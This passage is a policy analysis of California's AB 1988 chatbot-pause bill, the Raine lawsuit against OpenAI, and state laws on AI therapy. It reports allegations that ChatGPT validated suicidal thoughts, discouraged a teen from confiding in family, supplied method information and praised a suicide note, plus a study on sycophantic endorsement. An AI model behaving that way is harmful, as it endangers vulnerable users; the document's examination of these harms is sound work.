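Supporters of AB 1988 repeatedly cited the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

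The family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him extensive information about methods. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from lawyers for the family, alleges that this continued into his final hours.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The family wants the court to order the company to end conversations automatically when they turn to methods of self-harm or suicide.

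The copyright comparison supports a narrower measure than ending the conversation. When a chatbot blocks a request for the text of a novel, it refuses only that request and continues the conversation. If OpenAI can do this reliably for novels, it is fair to ask why it could not do the same for information about suicide methods. But such a filter would not have addressed the family's other allegations. A reply that praises a boy for keeping his feelings from his parents may contain no dangerous information, and the argument for ending the whole conversation is stronger in such cases.

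On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and said its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

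If the figure of 100 referrals is right, it helps OpenAI show that its safeguards often activated. It also supports the case for a compulsory stop, because the conversation could continue after each referral, and he still died. Under AB 1988, two crisis statements within three days would have stopped the replies and required a person to read the messages. In a case like this one, that human reader might have mattered more than the pause, but the bill left the decision to contact his parents to the operator's policy.

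No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the litigation could take years. In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT for coordinated handling and put them all on hold until a trial judge was assigned (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it allege that ChatGPT is designed in a way that fosters dependency, because it remembers personal details, is always available and tends to prolong conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that at a hearing on July 24 the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of lawsuits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more.

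### Four premises behind a compulsory pause

The argument for a pause like the one in AB 1988 can be set out as four premises:

1. The system can tell who is in crisis.
2. Continuing to talk with the chatbot makes matters worse for that person.
3. A break leads them to human help.
4. A human reviews the chat soon enough.

A pause could help some people even if one of these premises were only partly true. But a law that applies to every user depends on the premises being broadly true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

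#### Telling who is in crisis

Because suicidal intent is rare among users, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. AB 1988 protected against this by requiring the system to consider context and to detect a second statement before stopping the conversation.

The second protection is less effective than it would be if errors were independent, because the same people tend to set off the same detector. A novelist working on a chapter about a suicide may write similar sentences all evening, and a woman discussing an attempt from ten years ago will probably mention it more than once. If the system wrongly flags someone once, it is likely to do so again soon after. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users on any given occasion and errors were independent, requiring two flags would wrongly pause only one harmless user in 10,000. Because errors tend to recur for the same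 people, the actual share would probably be higher.

The bill's definition also covered a desire to harm others, so the system would have had to distinguish real threats from angry remarks about bosses and former partners. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that the definition could capture speech unrelated to a crisis. The Assembly Committee on Health's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Pellerin had passed on feedback that the definition might be too broad, and suggests refining it so that low-risk remarks would be less likely to cause a pause.

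Better detection would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Even clinicians find the mildest cases hard to classify, and this bill would have attached a serious consequence to the classification.

#### Whether more conversation makes matters worse

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 18 cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to harm, 11 involving harm to the user and seven to others. In one, ChatGPT allegedly exchanged messages with a 23-year-old Texan for four hours on the night he died, encouraging him and praising his suicide note. If this account is accurate, almost any interruption would have been better than continuing the conversation.

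The committee also cites a 2026 Stanford University study in *Science*, in which AI-generated answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. After even one exchange with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The study is good evidence that sycophancy affects how people behave, but it concerned interpersonal conflicts, not suicidal crises.

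A list of cases that ended badly can't show how often similar conversations did no harm or helped someone get through the night. Trials of supportive chatbots have found short-term benefits for milder symptoms, and newer general-purpose models respond better to suicidal users than the models in the earliest cases did. The second premise is therefore probably true of only some conversations.

AB 1988 could not separate these because its trigger depended on what the user wrote. In most cases on the committee's list, the alleged harm came from what the chatbot wrote. A more precise rule would stop the replies when the chatbot has endorsed a hopeless belief or discouraged someone from telling their family. Researchers have used language models to flag such replies in tests, and an operator could run a similar check before a reply reaches the user.

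A supporter of the bill could answer that this requires operators to catch failures their systems have already missed, whereas a user's second mention of suicide is a simpler signal. That is a reasonable argument for human review of more conversations, but a weaker one for stopping a conversation in which the chatbot has just persuaded the student to wake a flatmate.

#### Whether a break leads to human help

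Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at its April hearing that shutting down the chatbot would "force individuals into real relationship with humans who can help them" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Pellerin said the pause would break a pattern of dependency. It might for some people, but nobody has measured how many users contact another person when a chatbot stops replying.

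The sponsors relied on research into crisis counselling. Didi Hirsch argued that timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. According to the bill's findings, suicidal moments often involve acute distress more than a fixed intention, and time-based pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. All of this may be true, but it does not show that a chatbot helps by going silent. A counsellor who slows a conversation down stays on the line, whereas a student whose chatbot has stopped is alone with a phone number until they decide to use it.

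The finding about time-based pauses also stayed in the bill after Pellerin removed the timer. People may be able to wait out a break they know will last 20 minutes, but they may become more anxious while waiting for an unknown employee to decide what happens next, which could include closing the account or calling the authorities.

The best available evidence on what people do is not encouraging. In the first phase of the Sona trial, most of the people clinicians couldn't reach by phone went back to the chatbot. If Sona had been paused, some of them might have called a crisis line. Others might have opened ChatGPT, which would have had no record of what they had just said.

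In the sponsors' favour, the bill would also have required a warning, a non-judgmental message and, where technically feasible, links for reaching 988 immediately. An operator could test part of the third premise by comparing how many users tap those links when replies stop with how many do so when the conversation continues. The comparison would show only how many users tried to reach 988, not whether doing so helped them.

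#### How soon a person could review the chat

AB 1988 set no deadline for the review and required no clinical training for moderators, who could be any employee or agent of the operator. Users' waiting time would have depended on how many pauses there were and how many people the operator employed to review them.

No one has published the figures needed to calculate this, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an operator must review 300,000 pauses a week, each review takes 15 minutes, and each reviewer spends 40 hours a week on nothing else:

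300,000 × 15 minutes = 75,000 hours

75,000 hours ÷ 40 = 1,875 full-time reviewers

The operator would need 625 reviewers at five minutes a review, and 3,750 at 30 minutes. ChatGPT's worldwide figures suggest that 1.2 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 300,000 is a quarter of that. A law that applied only in California would produce far fewer pauses, unless the operator used the same system everywhere or the detector raised many false alarms.

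Those 1,875 people would still not guarantee a quick review. Spread evenly over the week, they would provide about 446 reviewers at any moment, who could clear about 1,786 cases an hour. That equals the average number of new pauses, so there would be no spare capacity. If pauses ran 50% above average for three hours late at night, about 2,680 cases would be waiting by the end, and the last person in the queue would wait an hour and a half. The operator could schedule more reviewers at night, but it would also have to cover holidays, illness and training.

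There would be constant pressure to shorten the reviews. Nobody could read a log as long as Sophie Rottenberg's in 15 minutes. In five minutes, a reviewer could read the flagged statement and a few messages around it, which is roughly the same context a classifier already has.

Baker told the April hearing that the bill relied on capabilities that companies already use, such as contextual detection, rate limiting and session controls. The California Academy of Family Physicians also argued that it would not impose an undue burden on developers. They are probably right about the software, but the capabilities Baker named do not include the operators' human reviewers. The state's fiscal estimate, which covered the courts and the public health department, did not include them either.

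A large AI company could afford 1,875 reviewers, and fewer might well be enough. The Sona clinicians phoned promptly, which shows that a fast response is possible with a few hundred participants and limited hours. If a small operator has no staff on duty at night, the student's pause could easily last until morning.

Human review also means that strangers read private messages, many of them from people who were never in danger. CCIA raised this objection, and also objected that the bill fixed the content of the warnings in law, so operators could not adapt them as clinical advice changed. The privacy concern is more serious because human review requires reading the conversation, whereas legislators could solve the other problem by letting a health agency update the wording.

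Funding could therefore do more to make the fourth premise true than any of the others. It would not settle the harder question of whether people who don't talk to the chatbot during the wait are safer than those who do.

### Harm from an abrupt refusal

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that a safety system can cause psychological harm by ending an emotional conversation with no transition. The paper calls this Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. The person may feel rejected or ashamed, and may be less willing to ask anyone for help afterwards.

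Ni and Yang's argument draws on attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and caregivers and now also covers adult relationships. A person who has confided in a chatbot may come to feel safe with it. A sudden switch from warm replies to a scripted warning may then feel like abandonment, particularly to someone with a history of rejection or trauma. Therapists have an ethical duty not to end treatment suddenly for much the same reason. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, since it shares no goals with the user and has no professional accountability, but they think the user can feel a similar loss.

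The paper is a viewpoint and reports no measurements of any of this. Its main example is one anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The user had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation and left them distressed and isolated. Other users cited in the paper described refusals as awkward or arbitrary, or said that they had to fight with the AI to get empathy. These accounts show that some people find abrupt refusals painful, but not how common this is, how long the distress lasts or whether it increases anyone's risk of suicide. People who felt relieved by an interruption would also have had less reason to post about it.

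Ni and Yang also conflate ending a conversation with declining a question. A chatbot that writes "I can't continue this conversation" has ended the chat, while one that declines a question and shows a helpline may still discuss everything else. They say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use refusals that end the dialogue, but under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not end conversations with suicidal users.

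Ni and Yang propose an alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If it later detected danger, it would acknowledge the person's feelings and explain in plain language which rule applied. It would then offer a choice of two to four safe next steps, such as a grounding exercise, a message to a trusted person or a planned call to a helpline. It would also make clear that the limit came from its design and was not the user's fault, and check that the plan was workable.

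Most of this is sensible and easy to try. One suggested closing line is more questionable. It tells users that they can keep building on their progress when they come back, which encourages them to return to the chatbot when the purpose was to connect them with someone else. Following the standard could also take too long. A user in immediate danger may need a short question and a phone number more than an explanation of safety rules.

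AB 1988 would have avoided some of the harm that Ni and Yang describe, because it required a warning before the pause and banned punitive language. But after the second statement, it offered no gradual transition and no choice about what happened next. An operator that wanted a gentler version could replace open-ended replies with a restricted mode, in which the chatbot helps only with immediate safety and contacting another person. The bill would not have allowed this during a pause, because it prohibited all conversational replies.

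### When Claude may end a chat

Anthropic has given its chatbot a way to end conversations, but tells it not to do so when a user may be in immediate danger. In August 2025, the company announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* that these two models could close a chat in its consumer apps. The feature was meant for extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children. Anthropic developed it mainly as a precaution in case AI models have some form of welfare, though it says it is deeply uncertain whether they do.

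Anthropic directed Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection had failed and there was no hope of a productive conversation, or when the user asked it to. Claude was not to end a chat at all if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Users could not send more messages in the closed chat, but they could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to take the conversation in a different direction. Neither option required a review, and their other chats were unaffected.

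AB 1988 would have required chatbots to halt the conversation in many of the situations where Anthropic told Claude to stay. The bill's rule came from Pellerin and Baker's worry about what the chatbot might write next. Anthropic's exception makes more sense if the greater danger is leaving the person with nobody to talk to, and it depends on Claude continuing to respond well.

The exception also depends on Claude recognising the risk. Someone who spends an hour insulting a chatbot may also be suicidal, and may mention it only once, in the middle of the abuse. If Claude misses that message and ends the chat, the exception won't help them.

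## How laws and regulators define therapy and wellness support

Therapists may ask a student whether they are thinking about suicide, question the student's belief that everything is hopeless, and judge how urgently the student needs help. US states license therapists, so a chatbot that does these things well may look more like an unlicensed therapist than a chatbot that gives a crisis number and stops replying. Whether its operator has broken the law depends on how the state's statute defines therapy, and these definitions differ considerably.

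Some legislatures allow only licensed people to provide therapy. Others restrict what a company or its chatbot may say the chatbot is. Utah defines a category of product and attaches duties to it. Any of these approaches could cover an app presented as an AI therapist, but the choice among them makes a large difference for a general-purpose chatbot that someone happens to confide in.

Suppose that, at one in the morning, the chatbot led the student through a breathing exercise, asked directly about suicide, and helped them question the idea that one bad exam would ruin their life. It then recommended the university's counselling service. A self-help book could have offered much of this. The operator has never described the chatbot as mental health care.

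### Restricting the service: Illinois, Nevada and New York

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in 2025. *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (BSRB, 2025), a paper for the advisory committees of Kansas's Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, reproduces the text. The Act's central rule is that no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health".

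The word "improve" makes this definition very broad. Diagnosis and treatment suggest a disorder, but many things can improve someone's mental health, including a good night's sleep and a kind message. The breathing exercise was meant to make the student feel better, so on a literal reading, the operator may have provided therapy in Illinois without a licence.

Other parts of the Act favour the operator. The phrase "provided to" improve mental health suggests that a service must have that purpose, and the operator offers a general-purpose chatbot for any task. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. The first two exemptions don't cover chatbots, because the Act limits religious counselling to clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support to people who have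 lived through mental illness or addiction.

The self-help exemption fits better, since this chatbot doesn't purport to offer therapy. But "materials" and "resources" suggest books, worksheets and videos, which are the same for everyone. A conversation that adapts to one student's troubles is more like a therapy session than a book. An Illinois regulator would probably leave an ordinary supportive chat alone, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

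The Act separately defines "therapeutic communication", which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. Chatbots often offer this kind of support, but the definition covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting. The Act uses the term only to limit how licensed professionals may use AI. Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states.

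As a result, a therapist in Chicago can't give a client a chatbot that offers reassurance between sessions, but the client can probably get the same reassurance lawfully from ChatGPT. The Act allows AI to draft treatment plans and recommendations if a professional reviews and approves them, but it has no such exception for AI that talks to clients. BSRB's summary makes the Act sound more flexible by suggesting that AI therapy is lawful with direct oversight by a clinician.

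The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, forbids AI systems from providing mental or behavioural healthcare or claiming that they can, according to BSRB's summary. Human providers may use AI only for administrative work and must independently review its output. Violations can bring fines of up to $15,000.

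The second half of the Nevada ban does not apply to an operator that has made no claims about therapy. The first half depends on whether the student's chat was healthcare. Few people would call a suggestion to breathe slowly healthcare, so the Nevada ban seems narrower than the Illinois one. Helping a suicidal person examine a hopeless belief is closer to what clinicians do, so it might count as healthcare even if the operator never mentioned therapy.

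A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable when the chatbot gives substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice of certain professions if a person gave it. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to an AI.

A flatmate who suggested slow breathing and a visit to the counselling service would not need a licence, so most of the student's chat would probably fall outside the New York bill. If the chatbot diagnosed major depression and gave a plan for treating it, the bill might apply even if the operator had never mentioned mental health in its marketing. But any existing uncertainty about what requires a professional licence would also apply to chatbots under the bill, and a cautious operator might respond by having its chatbot refuse more questions.

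### Restricting the claim: California's AB 489

A rule about what a chatbot claims to be avoids most of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether a conversation was therapy. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can go to court for an injunction (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

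AB 489 applies to a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so an operator can break the law through what its chatbot writes in a conversation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a lawsuit in which the mother of Sewell Setzer III alleges that a Character.AI chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Setzer died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of the service. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024, the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots might be escaping licensing laws because they are not human, and argued that the ban on false professional titles should apply to them too.

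AB 489 doesn't cover the student's chat unless the chatbot implied that it was a licensed professional, such as a psychologist. Regulators can check this by reading the transcript, so the rule is fairly easy to enforce. But the rule is also narrow. A chatbot that never implies that it is licensed could diagnose the student, recommend a treatment and get both wrong without breaching AB 489, though other laws might still apply.

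### Regulating the product: Utah

Utah's HB 452, which took effect in May 2025, permits mental health chatbots and regulates how companies supply them. The law covers a chatbot only if it uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It also applies only if the supplier represents that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can.

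The second part can cover a chatbot not marketed for mental health. A student who has heard friends praise ChatGPT for getting them through a breakup might reasonably believe that it can help manage anxiety, and "manage" is a much lower standard than "treat". The widespread use of general-purpose chatbots for emotional support could even be evidence of what reasonable people believe. An operator would answer that it offers the chatbot for any task and tells users the chatbot is not a therapist. The student's chat is therefore a borderline case in Utah, and a court would have to consider the product's reputation as well as its advertising.

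The law excludes products that only provide scripted output, such as guided meditations, and those that only analyse what a person writes to connect them with a human therapist. It probably would not have covered Woebot's scripted app, even though its developers built it for mental health, but it might cover a general-purpose chatbot. This distinction makes some sense because a developer can check a script before anyone reads it.

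If HB 452 applies, the supplier must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they can access it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The supplier may not sell users' messages or health information, or use those messages to choose which advertisements they see. It may share information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. *AI Use in Mental Health*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, explains that suppliers have a defence if they file a policy that meets a long list of requirements, such as involving a licensed therapist in the chatbot's development and putting users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

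A wrong classification has milder consequences in Utah than in Illinois. If an operator complies with Utah's law just in case, the student sees a notice that the chatbot is AI and gets better privacy. An operator that wanted to avoid any risk under the Illinois Act might have to stop its chatbot from comforting people at all.

Neither approach determines whether a chatbot must respond to suicidal users. Separate laws on companion chatbots, such as New York's, impose such duties.

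### The FDA's wellness policy

Under US federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges this intent largely from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. An app sold to treat depression is therefore regulated as a device, while an almost identical app sold to help people unwind may not be.

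In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's general wellness guidance covers a broader range of products. Under it, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness.

Under the FDA's guidance, stress management and better sleep count as general wellness, but treating an anxiety disorder does not. Makers may mention a chronic condition only to claim that a healthy habit may help people reduce their risk of the condition or live well with it, and only if that connection is well established. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly to give makers more freedom with wearable devices that estimate measures such as blood pressure.

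The FDA judges whether a product is low-risk partly by whether it is invasive or implanted, and whether it uses a technology that could endanger people without regulatory controls. These criteria are easier to apply to a wristband than to a chatbot, because a chatbot can harm a user without physical contact, for example by agreeing that their situation is hopeless.

A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't need the wellness policy to stay outside device regulation, because its maker doesn't intend it for any particular health purpose. The student's chat falls outside for that reason, so the FDA never has to decide whether it was low-risk. Woebot had to deal with the agency's marketing rules, but ChatGPT did not, even though many more people in distress use it. Device law therefore puts the greater burden on companies that openly say they want to treat people.

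In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency asked it to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with depression, then variations such as a version sold without a prescription. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee's advice does not bind the agency, and the discussion concerned products intended as treatment, so it did little to clarify the regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots.

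### How California rewrote SB 903

California's legislature tried to combine several of these approaches in one bill, SB 903, and kept changing its definitions. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026. Its title and much of its early wording came from the Illinois Act. The California Psychological Association and other groups representing mental health professionals and providers sponsored the bill, and a health workers' union later joined them.

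The biggest changes came between the April text, which the Senate's privacy committee analysed before its hearing, and the July text.

| Subject | April 7 text | July 2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of psychotherapy services | To diagnose, treat or improve a mental health or substance use condition | To diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder |
| Emotional support and empathy in a clinical or professional setting | Listed as psychotherapeutic communication | Not listed, and general wellness guidance excluded |
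| What companies could not do | Provide, advertise or offer psychotherapy without a licensed professional | Advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot |
| When AI could communicate with clients directly | If it was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software | If a licensed professional reviewed and approved it, or the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use |

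The word "improve" in the April text would have raised the same problem for the student's chat as in Illinois. The June text dropped that word and defined psychotherapy as services to "diagnose, or treat" a disorder. It still excluded peer support, religious counselling, and publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer psychotherapy. The new definition made the operator's position much safer, because nobody had diagnosed the student with a disorder and the chatbot was not trying to treat one.

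The July text also excluded "general wellness education, instruction, or guidance" from psychotherapeutic communication if it was meant to promote overall health rather than treat a specific disorder or concern. Advice about sleep fits this exclusion easily. Helping the student question a hopeless belief fits less well, because it responds to a specific concern. But the July definition, like the April one, covered only interactions in a clinical or professional setting, so it would not cover the student's conversation with a chatbot in their bedroom.

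The ban on companies changed just as much. In April it covered the therapy service itself, as in Illinois, but from June it covered only claims to provide therapy, and only when a company offered the supposed therapy through a companion chatbot. In August, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) accordingly described SB 903 as a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, with added rules for AI in formal health settings. An operator that made no such claim would have been unlikely to violate the ban, however its chatbot behaved.

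#### Two opposite uses of the FDA

The change to the FDA exception reversed its meaning. The April text allowed AI to communicate directly with clients if the tool was consistent with guidance on wellness products, which the FDA mostly does not regulate. A stress app could have qualified without FDA review, but an app that claimed to treat depression would have fallen outside that guidance.

The June text required the tool to have FDA approval for that use. The app that claimed to treat depression would therefore be exempt if the FDA had approved it, but the stress app would lose its exemption. Both versions also required the tool to comply with HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records.

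The June version makes more sense if the aim is to protect patients. A wellness classification means that a maker has limited its claims. It doesn't show that a chatbot responds well to someone in crisis. But read strictly, the June text would have allowed very few products. The FDA uses the word "approval" only for its most demanding review, which is mainly for high-risk devices. Most other devices reach the market by easier routes, such as clearance. The July text fixed this by accepting tools that the agency had "approved or cleared".

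The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found two other problems in the June text. First, the text regulated the "use of artificial intelligence" but defined it as administrative or supplementary support, such as scheduling appointments or drafting notes. This implied that a company could hand psychotherapy over to AI entirely, because that would fall outside the definition. Second, the text exempted any AI tool that the FDA had authorised, which made the narrower exception for chatbots pointless. Padilla agreed to remove both.

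#### Screening and triage

The student's chat might still have come under SB 903 when the chatbot asked about suicide. The July text defined triage or screening as assessing someone's concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, what kind of problem they have or what level of care would suit them. No person or company could let AI do this, or detect emotions or mental states, without review and approval by a licensed professional.

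The chatbot arguably screened the student when it used their answer to decide whether to recommend the counselling service. If it had recommended only the 988 crisis line, the operator could have argued that a crisis line does not provide psychotherapy. It would be strange for the law to treat recommending the crisis line more leniently than recommending the counselling service. No licensed professional would have been available at that hour to approve either recommendation.

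SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, requires operators to have protocols for responding to suicidal ideation, and they can hardly respond to it without detecting it. If the triage rule had applied to ordinary consumer chatbots, an operator could have broken one law by complying with the other. A court would probably have avoided this conflict by limiting the triage rule to AI connected with professional care. The drafters could have avoided it by adding an explicit exception for crisis detection.

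The rule in SB 903 had a more immediate effect on clinics. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected that it would restrict tools that screen patients and direct them to the right care. They also argued that parts of SB 903 were probably redundant because existing law already forbids unlicensed psychotherapy.

The second argument has some merit. California already makes it an offence to treat a mental condition without a licence, and AB 489 applies the rules on professional titles to AI. But neither law specifies when a supportive conversation becomes treatment, so a clearer definition would have added something to existing law. SB 903's sponsors also wanted someone to be accountable. A client can complain to a licensing board about a therapist, who may lose the right to practise, but chatbots are not licensed.

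#### Who would have enforced it

Enforcement against chatbots was one of the weaker parts of SB 903. An earlier version would have let California's Department of Consumer Affairs impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The July text gave jurisdiction to the "appropriate" licensing board, which could seek an injunction or restraining order.

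The California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that dividing cases among licensing boards would not work well for a chatbot that offered therapy without naming a profession. If the chatbot claimed to be a marriage therapist, the case would go to the Board of Behavioral Sciences. If it only offered to treat anxiety, the case might belong to the boards responsible for doctors, psychologists, nurses or therapists, and each could reasonably think another should act. Illinois avoids this problem by giving one department authority over everyone.

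The board had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. Its examples all concerned therapists' own conduct, such as using AI to write notes without the complainant's consent. It expected SB 903 to add about 150 complaints a year, a 5% increase, and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate the cost of pursuing employers or chatbots.

The board also asked Padilla to consider apps that help clients practise cognitive behavioural therapy skills between sessions, which it thought could be useful under a licensed professional's supervision. Its staff were unsure whether the July text allowed them, because that depended on whether the apps counted as self-help material. The same doubt arises when a general-purpose chatbot teaches the student to question a hopeless thought, although the operator has the simpler defence that it was not providing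 psychotherapy.

#### The veto

Legislators amended SB 903 again on August 21. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes a ban on offering or advertising therapy that still applied only when a companion chatbot provided it.

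Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the bill's restrictions. One example was the requirement that a licensed professional directly approve routine screening decisions. Under the bill, AI could have scored a patient's mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

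His example closely resembles the hospitals' complaint about screening tools. It concerns what happens inside a clinic, and a narrower bill could address it while still banning companies from advertising chatbots as therapists. Separating clinical use from advertising would also make it easier to define therapy for consumer chatbots, because SB 903 used the same terms to regulate a hospital's questionnaire and a company's advertisement.

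On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which applies to healthcare more generally. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, and it bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also brings healthcare chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. The rule on reserved functions does not list emotional support, so whether it could apply to the student's chat depends on what the older licensing laws count as treatment.

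## Tests for telling wellness support from clinical care

According to Ibarra, Senator Padilla intended SB 903 to allow AI to handle administration and to support clinicians, but not to practise psychotherapy. Few people would object to that principle, but an operator also needs a test it can apply to a real conversation, and a regulator or judge who applies the same test should get the same answer.

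Lawmakers, clinicians and operators rely on at least five tests and often mix them. A conversation with a chatbot would count as clinical care if:

1. the maker presents the product as able to diagnose, treat or prevent a mental disorder (the claim test);
2. the conversation is about a mental disorder, its symptoms or its treatment (the topic test);
3. the chatbot uses a method that belongs to a recognised psychological treatment (the technique test);
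4. the user has a diagnosable disorder or is in serious danger (the severity test);
5. the chatbot reaches a conclusion about this particular user's diagnosis, treatment or need for care (the judgment test).

Under each test, a conversation that doesn't meet the condition is wellness support.

### Claims and topics

The claim test, which lawyers call intended use, is the easiest to enforce. An investigator can read the advertisements without seeing anyone's private messages, and the maker knows before launch which rules apply. But people can disagree about what a maker claims. In April 2026 California's Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development said that Woebot and Wysa make no medical claims, although both teach cognitive behavioural therapy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a letter from two of the bill's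 sponsors that lists Wysa among products that companies advertise as "AI Therapists".

A test based on the maker's claims fails when a chatbot treats someone even though its maker never claimed that it provides treatment. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has panic disorder and asks for help getting over it. The chatbot writes a twelve-week programme, sets her a task each day and adjusts the next one when she reports back. She is now following a course of treatment.

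The topic test would cover her case, because she named a disorder. It is also easy to automate, since a classifier can detect mentions of panic disorder far more reliably than the disorder itself. But it would also cover a nursing student revising the symptoms of schizophrenia, and a man who wants to understand his sister's diagnosis before he visits her.

The test fails more seriously with users who never mention a disorder. Someone with anorexia who asks for a lighter lunch seems to be asking only about food. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them weight-loss tips. Many magazines print the same tips, but they were dangerous here because people with eating disorders were reading them.

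### Techniques

It seems natural to define therapy by its methods, since therapists spend years learning them. Those methods can also work without a therapist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a small study of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot's scripted exercises for two weeks had significantly lower depression. It also cites preliminary research in which such chatbots produced about half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy. An exercise that can relieve symptoms can presumably also be wrong for some people.

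The technique test can't separate a student preparing for an exam from a person with panic disorder if both get the same instructions for slow breathing. Slow breathing may be all the student needs. But a person with panic disorder often fears the bodily sensations themselves, such as a racing heart, and therapy aims to teach them that the sensations are harmless. If they use slow breathing to make the sensations stop, they may go on believing that something terrible would have happened otherwise. *Dismantling Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Panic Disorder* (Schmidt et al., 2000) found that breathing training added no clear benefit to the rest of the therapy.

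The test fails in the other direction for the thought record, a worksheet from cognitive behavioural therapy on which people write down what happened, what they thought and felt, the evidence for and against the thought, and a more balanced version of it. David Burns's self-help book *Feeling Good* (1980) taught millions of readers to do something very similar without a clinician. A rule could still treat the worksheet as therapy when a chatbot offers it and as reading when a bookshop sells it, but its basis would be the chatbot's replies to what the person writes rather than the technique.

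### Severity

A test based on the user's condition comes closest to what most people worry about, because a clumsy reply that wastes a few minutes of time for someone nervous about an exam could harm someone with severe depression.

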